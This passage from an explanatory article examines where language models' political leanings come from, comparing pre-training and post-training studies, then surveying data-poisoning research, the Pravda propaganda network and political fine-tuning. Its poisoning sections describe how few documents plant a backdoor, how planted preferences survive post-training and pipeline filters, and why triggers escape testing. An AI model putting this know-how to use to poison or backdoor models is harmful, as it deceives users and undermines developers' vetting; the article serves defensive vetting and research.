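If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine human judges could not tell which language each prompt had used. The judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other places. With a language model as the judge, the share for questions about China was 69% for answers from Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users of ChatGPT and of two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

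The sixth study went beyond China, to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Models gave more pro-government answers in the national language than in English where the press is less free, but where it is freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more pro-government in English. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's companion website, reports the same relationship for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This analysis drops any question that a model refused, which matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro because it refused a third of the questions.

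Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, and that each has other possible explanations. Text in Chinese might be friendlier to China than text in English even without a propaganda department. Countries with a free press differ from countries without one in many other ways. Nobody can test a commercial model trained on a web without state media, because no such model exists. The commercial models had also all been through post-training, so a difference between their Chinese and English answers could have arisen there, for instance because the developer had fewer examples in Chinese. This possibility bears directly on the dispute with Bladon and Bent.

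Comparing languages can also miss a political leaning. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, explains that a model equally favourable to China in both languages will show little difference between them, and gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example. In the Nature paper, an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. DeepSeek probably trains on more Chinese text than OpenAI does, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The company's post-training choices, made under China's rules for developers, seem at least as likely a cause.

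### The same model before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent held pre-training fixed by comparing the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Western companies made three of the models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and Chinese companies made the other four (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

The test uses short invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. One side claims a navigation error and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably, A or B. Bladon and Bent filled in every pairing of eight countries, swapped the order of the names and wrote versions with the roles of aggressor and defender reversed. They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, because a model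 that really favours China should then switch its answer. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which answers switched reliably.

The results are given as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country, so zero means both are equally likely. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15, which is odds of 0.86 to 1 in favor of China, or a 46% chance. The chat version scored +2.91, which is 18 to 1, or 95%. Post-training multiplied the odds by about 21. The other Chinese model families changed much less.

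| Model family | Odds on China, base model | Odds on China, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.86 | 18 |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| GLM 4 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

All three Western families moved against China. If that counts as moving towards the maker's side, six of the seven families did so, all except Yi.

Six out of seven families moving towards the maker's side is weak evidence. Seven coin tosses will split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.032. But two of the families are hard to interpret. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its preference between them means very little. The base version of GLM behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained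 on instructions. Of the other five families, four moved towards the maker's side, and five coin tosses will split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 37.5% of the time.

"The maker's side" is also a loose description. Mistral is French, but when tested in English its chat model disfavoured France as well as China, with odds of about 0.23 to 1. It favoured France only when the whole test was in French.

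The case for post-training therefore rests largely on Qwen, where the shift is large and held up under several checks. The shift stayed in the same direction when Bladon and Bent reworded the question. A system prompt asking for neutrality reduced the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still a clear preference. When asked about invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

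In one check, Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. The odds fell to 2.3 to 1, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Someone chatting with Qwen would probably see a much milder preference than 18 to 1.

### What a neutral base model may contain

Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one detectable with a multiple-choice test. A base model asked to pick A or B may not use what it has learned about the two countries.

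*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B continued 84 openings, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model continued that one with "be a disaster for the American people" and an opening about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". The chat model summarised the arguments or described the policy on every political prompt. So the base model had plenty of partisan material but no consistent leaning, and the opening determined which side it took. An average over many prompts could easily come out neutral. Something similar may have happened in the geopolitical test, since a base model trained on both Chinese state commentary and American criticism of it may divide its probability between A and B.

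Tam also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In earlier work, a simple classifier had learned to separate Republican from Democratic members of Congress using the activations that their 190,491 tweets produced in the chat model. Given one tweet from each party, it would correctly tell which was which about 93.5% of the time. The classifier defines a direction in the space of activations, and projecting a text's activations onto that direction gives the text a partisan score. Across the 84 prompts, scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 for the chat model.

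Tam then pushed both models' activations in particular political directions while they generated text. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. A stronger intervention in the earlier work, along the whole partisan direction, did make the chat model reverse its stances. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan material from the model's normal output without deleting it.

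That conclusion is plausible for this model, but some of the support is thin. Tam studied one small model and trained the classifier only on the chat version, so, as Tam warns, the base model's scores can't be read as left or right. The pushes moved both models' scores equally, which Tam takes as a sign that the chat model's representations still respond. But this would happen with any model, because adding a fixed amount in a given direction always changes the score by the same number. The better evidence is that the chat model's activations still separate the two parties, and that a strong push along that direction changes what the model writes. Even this is not necessarily a defect, because a chatbot that can explain both parties' views on healthcare has to represent the difference somehow.

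A fairer comparison of base and chat models needs a test that suits both. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, built one from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. They showed a model one politician's answers to 60 questions and had it predict the answer to the next, which a base model can do by continuing the pattern. They repeated this for 192 members of parliament and measured the model's bias on that question as the difference between its average prediction and the politicians' average answer.

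For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average size of the bias over seven statements was 9.2 percentage points before post-training and 9.4 after. The base model was therefore already biased, and post-training barely changed the average size of the bias, though it reversed the direction on some statements. For example, the base model overestimated by 21 points the level of agreement that a child does best with one parent at home full-time, while the post-trained model underestimated it by 27.

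Even this test can be distorted if a base model favors one answer regardless of the statement. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, overestimated support for both the free-market statement and the redistribution statement, which looks more like a bias toward predicting "yes" than a political leaning. A base model from the Olmo family answered "no" to everything.

The word "base" also calls for caution because earlier chat models can shape a base model's training data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pre-training data of Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. A leaning from one model's post-training could therefore enter the next model's pre-training, and someone comparing the next model's base and chat versions would then wrongly attribute it to pre-training.

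### Post-training can install a leaning by itself

Post-training can clearly override whatever political leaning a base model has. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. They trained base models on reworded versions of some of them, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. After training on example answers alone, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were Democratic ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mix. The models usually ended up more lopsided than their data. Their answers to questions outside the training set also shifted, but by less.

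A second round of training on balanced example answers brought the models back to the middle, but a round on balanced preference judgements left them leaning almost as much as before. In the second case, a vetter who inspected only the last dataset would have found it even-handed and passed a model that still leaned heavily to one side.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Much of the conflict between the two papers from May disappears once the differences in language, topic and method are clear.

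Language accounts for more of the disagreement between the two studies than any other factor. Bladon and Bent's main result comes from prompts in English, while the Nature paper by Waight and colleagues is mostly about the difference between Chinese and English. Bladon and Bent also measured that difference, and their figures for base models support the Nature paper. All seven base models moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.32 log-odds on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. If language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction less than 2% of the time. Post-training did not reliably widen the gap, since five chat models moved towards China in Chinese and two moved away. So the language effect that Waight and colleagues describe seems to exist before post-training, as they would expect.

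The effect is small, however. Without the two doubtful families, Mistral and GLM, the average multiplier drops to about 1.2. The translations are also a problem, because Bladon and Bent had Claude write the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style could itself evoke friendlier associations with China.

The two teams studied topics that hardly overlap. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions, which official text covers heavily. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. Bladon and Bent's invented airspace incident between China and Canada fits these conditions poorly. Their symmetrical scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the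 Chinese government's line is firmest. Qwen's preference for China was about as strong on procedural subjects such as trade and espionage as on heated ones such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes. If the preference came from scripted news, it should be stronger on the subjects the scripts cover.

Each method cancels out part of a model's political leaning. Subtracting English answers from Chinese ones removes any leaning that a model has in both languages, which post-training could easily produce. Comparing a base model with its chat version removes whatever they share, including most of what they learned from the corpus. Both teams can therefore be right about the effect they measured, but Bladon and Bent claim more in their title than their method can support.

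The idea that base models are neutral does not fit left-right politics especially well either. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its chat versions in the survey by Ceron and colleagues. Base models may appear neutral only in geopolitical scenarios, or only in tests that force a choice between two letters.

Pre-training probably determines which political positions a model can reproduce and how they vary between languages, while post-training has more influence on which position it takes by default. If so, a buyer of an English-language chatbot would learn more from the post-training data than from the pre-training corpus. A government that deploys a model in a language dominated by one state's media has more reason to worry about the corpus, and needs to test the model in that language.

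### An experiment that would decide

Separating the effects of the training corpus and post-training requires varying both. The simplest design uses two corpora, identical except that one has had its state-coordinated or partisan text removed, and two post-training datasets with different political leanings. Training on all four combinations produces four chat models. If their leaning follows the corpus whichever post-training data they received, the corpus is the source. The reverse result would point to post-training. A mixed result would show whether one kind of post-training cancels the effect of the corpus while another does not. Researchers would need to repeat each run with different random starting points, test in at least two languages, and use a test that works on base models, such as the one Haller and colleagues built.

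*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes "cross-tuning", in which researchers swapped the instruction data of two existing base models and checked whether 32 cognitive biases followed the base model or the instructions. The biases originated in pretraining, and finetuning modified them. Applying the same swap to political leaning would take little compute, because it requires no new pretraining. It would show whether pretraining or finetuning matters more for those two models, but not which documents in the corpus were responsible.

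Bladon and Bent suggest testing copies of Olmo models saved at successive points in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) shows that this is practical by applying a test of social stereotypes to saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The overall bias score was 0.43 after 300 training steps, 0.55 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 66,200, so three-quarters of that rise came in the first 15% of the steps. Researchers could do the same with political questions, but this would only show when the leaning appeared, and they would still have to change the data to find the cause.

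The full experiment is affordable if the models are small. At $2 per GPU-hour, the main pre-training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost roughly $2 million. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text needs about 1/32 of the computing power, or about $60,000. Two corpora with three runs each would cost under $400,000, plus a little for post-training. However, the result might not hold for the larger models that people use. In the Nature paper's audits, the gap between Chinese and English answers was wider for Claude Opus than for the smaller Claude Sonnet, so a 1-billion-parameter model could well understate the influence of the corpus.

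## Experiments with small amounts of poisoned data

State media text mostly gets into a training corpus because there is so much of it. Poisoning, by contrast, means deliberately adding text to the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The amount of text this takes matters a lot for vetting, because a large amount is much easier to find than a small one.

Discussions of poisoning often conflate two effects. A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a chatbot might praise a candidate whenever a prompt contains a certain string of nonsense words, which hardly any voter would type. The other effect is a general change in a model's leanings or factual claims, which would make the chatbot slightly more favourable to the candidate in every conversation. Political vetting is mostly concerned with general changes,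 but the best-known result on poisoning is about backdoors.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The amount of clean text grew with model size, so the largest models trained on about 20 times as much as the smallest.

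To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a language model gives to the average token in a text, so random tokens score higher than fluent writing. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size by the end of training.

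For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger corpora safer. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

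Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. This may offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger corpus and explain why their number matters more than their share. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too. If a phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, no clean text contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. A well-known politician or a tax, by contrast, may appear in millions of other documents, all of which influence what the model writes on the subject.

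The study did not test political persuasion. The planted behaviours were producing gibberish, switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it would take to change a model's politics.

In the language-switching experiment, the team planted the backdoor in a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at different speeds in the three versions they tried. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some backdoors from pre-training partly survive post-training, and that the post-trained models behave normally on ordinary prompts.

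### Changing what a model prefers

A year before Souly's study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor and one general change, which they called "belief manipulation", in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. For belief manipulation, the poisoned text favoured one product in each of 50 comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson, and the wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

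The researchers then post-trained the models on example answers and preference judgements, and tested them on held-back questions. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One backdoor, which produced gibberish, survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but the team tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%. The 0.1% rate amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents, or roughly a million for each comparison.

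At the same rate, poisoning the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would take 33 billion poisoned tokens. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether a general change requires poisoning a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed amount of text.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) varied model size and the poisoning rate. They planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They counted a model as preferring Citroën if it gave a higher probability to an answer in Citroën's favour than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then instruction-tuned each model by training it on clean example answers, and tested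 it again.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the planted company than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, base model | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% poison, base model | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
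| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, poisoning moved base models of every size by about 20 points. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest 14%. Some of the remaining shift may be noise. The 709-million-parameter model, for example, ended up with a smaller shift from the highest rate of poisoning than from the lowest.

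Graf's figures suggest that the amount of poisoned data may matter more than its share for preferences too. At 40 training tokens per parameter, a rate of 0.01% for the smallest model and a rate of 0.001% for the 709-million-parameter model both come to between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. The two base models shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger one trained on 11 times as much text. Another comparison fits less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.

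It would be risky to conclude that post-training protects large models. The largest model in Graf's study had 1.3 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues still found the planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion after two stages of post-training. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang's models trained on far more poisoned text, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Post-training may also hide a preference without deleting it, as Tam concluded about partisan material in Llama 3.1.

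Neither study planted a political opinion. A small model probably has no strong preference between Citroën and Renault, as the clean models' near-even scores suggest, so the poisoned data had little existing preference to overcome. The test also compares the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so a model that shifts by 10 points on it might still write a balanced comparison when asked for one.

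### Overwriting what a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested statements that a model has already learned, which are closer to well-covered political facts. They continued pre-training Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a small set of texts about 52 established facts, such as the capital of France. Some texts stated the fact correctly and the rest gave a plausible false answer.

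When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. As the share rose, the models mostly switched from one answer to the other, often abruptly after a long period without change, and did not become much less certain. Questions in Russian about the same facts produced more confused answers and fewer planted ones.

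These percentages are not comparable with Graf's, because Graf's 0.1% is a share of all the pre-training data, while Churina's 10% is a share of a short additional round of training that covered only the 52 facts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to poisoning a web corpus, but a better guide to what could happen when a developer updates a model on a narrow batch of recent text. The poisoning also did wider damage, as the models got much worse at a test of common sense and, in later stages of training, often justified their false answers with repetitive fragments. A developer who ran ordinary quality tests would probably notice these problems.

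The number of documents per claim has a more gradual effect on beliefs than on backdoors. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. There was no threshold like the one Souly and colleagues found between 100 and 250 documents.

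The experiments suggest that planted text has the most influence where the training data contains little else on the subject. A few hundred pages about a national leader would be outnumbered by millions of others. The same number about a local official, or in a language with little text online, might be most of what the model learns on the subject. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with less training data. Nobody has tested this directly with political opinions, though doing so would be fairly cheap at the sizes Graf used.

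### What existing filters let through

Graf and colleagues also measured how much planted text would get through the filters that developers already use. They took stored copies of 181,857 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much open training data, and found readers' comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in these copies with their own text, leaving the live websites unchanged, then ran the pages through the steps used to make Dolma 3.

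The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Rules about matters such as length and repetition then let 28.8% of the pages through, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplied together, the three filters passed 5.5%. The overall estimate is:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The 0.13% is a share of all the pages in the sample, most of which had no comments. About 4% of the inserted comments survived.

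The inserted text had little effect on what the filters rejected, so the 96% rejection rate does not show that they are a strong defence. They passed 7.2% of the pages with their original comments, not much more than 5.5%. They reject most web pages anyway, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. If a filter removes nearly the same share of planted and ordinary text, the proportion of planted text in the corpus hardly falls. A filter that removes duplicate documents made no difference.

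These figures come from one open pipeline and a simulation. Large companies may filter differently, and websites may block many comments before a crawler collects them, so the real rate could be lower.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 planted ones, and a vetter draws a random sample of 500,000. The sample covers one document in 2,000, so on average it will contain an eighth of a planted document. The chance that it contains at least one is:

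1 − (1 − 0.0005)^250 ≈ 12%

To raise the chance to 95%, the vetter would need to sample about 12 million documents. On average, three of these would be planted, and someone would still have to recognise them.

The sample of 500,000 is still more than large enough to estimate the overall political balance. If 5% of the documents lean left, the margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points. It would be the same for a corpus a hundred times as large, because it depends on the number of documents sampled. The chance of catching a rare document depends instead on the share of the corpus sampled. The 250 documents, at 0.000025% of the corpus, are also too few to change the estimated balance noticeably.

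Larger amounts of poison are easier to catch. The next table applies the same sample to the rates in Graf's experiments and assumes that planted documents are about as long as the others.

| Planted documents in a billion | Expected number in a sample of 500,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 10,000 (0.001%) | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 500 | Almost 100% |

This makes political vetting somewhat easier. If changing a model's general preferences requires poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, a sample will contain hundreds of the poisoned documents. Each may look like an ordinary opinion piece, but several hundred texts making the same claim are easier to notice than one.

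Running a classifier over the whole corpus avoids the limits of sampling but produces false alarms. In Ceron's test, Qwen wrongly gave a political leaning to about 10% of neutral news articles. A classifier with a much lower false-positive rate of 0.1% would still flag about a million clean documents. If it also caught 225 of the 250 planted documents, only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be planted.

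One person reading a million documents at 30 seconds each would need about four working years, which a large developer could afford. A second classifier with the same error rate could cut the million to a thousand, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Recognizing poisoned text is the harder problem, because both the classifier and the human reader need examples of what to look for. Fine-tuning experiments have shown that a model can even pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it.

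A filter doesn't have to find every poisoned document to prevent a backdoor. Since 100 documents were too few in Souly's experiments, removing 150 of the 250 might be enough. But a developer who has removed 150 poisoned documents doesn't know whether 100 or 10,000 are left.

The 12% figure applies only when the vetter doesn't know what to search for. Vetting is much easier when the vetter does know. An index of the kind behind OLMoTrace can find every copy of a known phrase in trillions of tokens within seconds, and a list of web addresses is even simpler to check.

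### Defences before and after training

If a network of websites publishes the same article 500 times, a developer can remove the duplicates and keep one copy. This doesn't work against texts that make the same claim in different words or in translation. Filters for garbled text might catch the documents that Souly and colleagues used, since most of each one was gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues expect belief-manipulation texts to get past most filters because they consist of normal English sentences.

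Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs, which makes sense because a good paraphrase should keep the claims.

Provenance records seem more promising for political vetting. For each document, a developer would keep the web address, the crawl date and, ideally, a note of which passages came from the site's owner and which from visitors. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering visitors' comments separately or dropping them, treating pages that accept anonymous posts with more caution, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. If an investigator later exposes a propaganda network, the developer can look up how many of its pages went into each model and leave them out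 of the next model's training data. Records can't undo past training, and they help little with text that has spread far from its source, like the official Chinese phrases that Waight and colleagues found on commercial sites.

Testing the finished model works much better for general changes than for backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see normal behaviour. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was three words from a list of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion combinations, and trying a million a second would take about four years. More efficient search methods exist, but researchers need models with known backdoors to test them on. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors for this purpose. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open English and French models that contain such backdoors. After a certain three-word Latin phrase, the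 models switch from English to French or German. In the versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters, this works more than 98% of the time.

A general change doesn't depend on a trigger, so a tester can look for it by asking about the subject. Smaller shifts take many more questions to detect. A shift of 19 points, as in Graf's largest base model, takes about 110 questions to each of two models, one poisoned and one clean, while the 2.6 points that remained after tuning take about 5,800 to each. A commercial chatbot has no clean model to compare it with. Without one, a tester can find that the chatbot favours one side but can't show that anyone planted the preference.

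Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. Developers have this advantage more than outsiders, who usually can't see the data.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-documented attempt to influence chatbots by filling the web with political text. It consists of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

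The network's pages could reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or its search tool. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for them in training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

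The 250-document result that DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm concerned a backdoor, so Graf's lowest rate, 0.001%, is a closer comparison. But all the poison for a given model in that experiment pushed a single preference, while the 40,000 Pravda pages cover many stories. For most claims, the share of the corpus must be far smaller. DFRLab's prediction that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore stronger than its evidence, though it's more plausible for obscure claims that nobody else has written about.

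Developers filter the archive, so an archived page may also never reach a model. To check, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the openings of known articles and tested whether it would continue them word for word. The test could not cover most Pravda pages because the model's training data end in December 2023, before those pages existed. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Reciting an article does not show that a model would endorse its claim when asked about it, and DFRLab did not report whether this model would.

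Most of the evidence about chatbots' answers comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The test used 15 false narratives, according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). The Decoder reports that in August 2025, six of ten chatbots gave NewsGuard the fabricated claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but that test covered false news claims in general, so it doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence.

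*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeated each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and only four of those used it to support a false claim.

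They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. If they are right, much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from differences in method. But their own 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the result a lot. They also tested only four chatbots, while NewsGuard tested ten.

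They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The citations came from narrow prompts, such as those about particular laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, for which a search finds few other pages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats this pattern as evidence against grooming, which the researchers would expect to affect all kinds of prompts.

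That last step is doubtful. Someone who floods the web with a story will have the most success when no one else covers it, so successful flooding would also produce citations on narrow prompts. An article in Lawfare describes flooding and data voids as working together, with a false story spreading through fringe outlets until it fills the gap and chatbots then summarising what they find. Alyukov and colleagues allow that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their evidence does show that the network has little effect on subjects that ordinary news organisations cover, which is reassuring for most users.

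The dispute is mainly about search, since the chatbots in the reply's test could look things up, and Sadeghi and Blachez also write of the network infiltrating "retrieved data". Chatbot operators can fix the search problem by blocking the sites. It is still unknown whether training on Pravda text has changed any model. Researchers could test this by asking open-weight models from before and after the network's growth, with search switched off, about claims that only Pravda sites have published.

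At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has filtered the Pravda network out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde blocked known propaganda sites, including the network's, but still found a lot of pro-Kremlin material in the Russian text. It then sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. Tilde reasoned that Russian websites mostly present one view of the war and LGBT rights because Russian law punishes dissent on both.

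Deleting whole topics takes few resources and doesn't require a classifier to judge opinions, but it also removes Russian-language criticism of the war along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They expect that some propaganda remains and that the model may occasionally repeat it. They haven't measured how often this happens, because they know of no suitable test of political bias for most of the model's languages and lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter for comparison.

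## Experiments with fine-tuning, including on data that look harmless

Fine-tuning can change a model's political leaning with far less text than pre-training. A few hundred examples, usually questions with answers, can be enough, and someone could read that many in an afternoon. But recent experiments suggest that reading them won't always reveal their effect, because a dataset can shift a model's politics even when a reader would object to none of its examples.

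### Deliberate shifts

An early example of political fine-tuning is RightWingGPT, described in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and its answers were rated left-leaning on 14 of them. Rozado then fine-tuned a related OpenAI model to lean right, using 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model rephrased this material to expand the dataset, which reached 5,282 pairs according to a post reproduced in *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread. The computing for the whole project cost less than $300.

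RightWingGPT gave right-of-centre answers even on tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data. Political tests cover much the same issues, so this is less surprising than it sounds. The project mainly showed that deliberately shifting a model's politics takes little money and data. Anyone who saw the data would have recognised its purpose at once.

Companies have since shifted the political answers of much larger models. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained a version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1, called *R1 1776*, to answer questions the original avoided. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 subjects censored in China and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages. In an example from eWeek, a tester asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek's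 model restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed the risk that China would retaliate against American firms.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and language models to judge how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise the answer. It also found that mathematics and reasoning scores held up. The evasion test can't establish that the model is "unbiased", as the company calls it, because a model that answered every question with one-sided criticism of Beijing would pass. Perplexity chose both the training subjects and the test, so an outside vetter would want a separate set of questions.

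### Scores that move whatever the data

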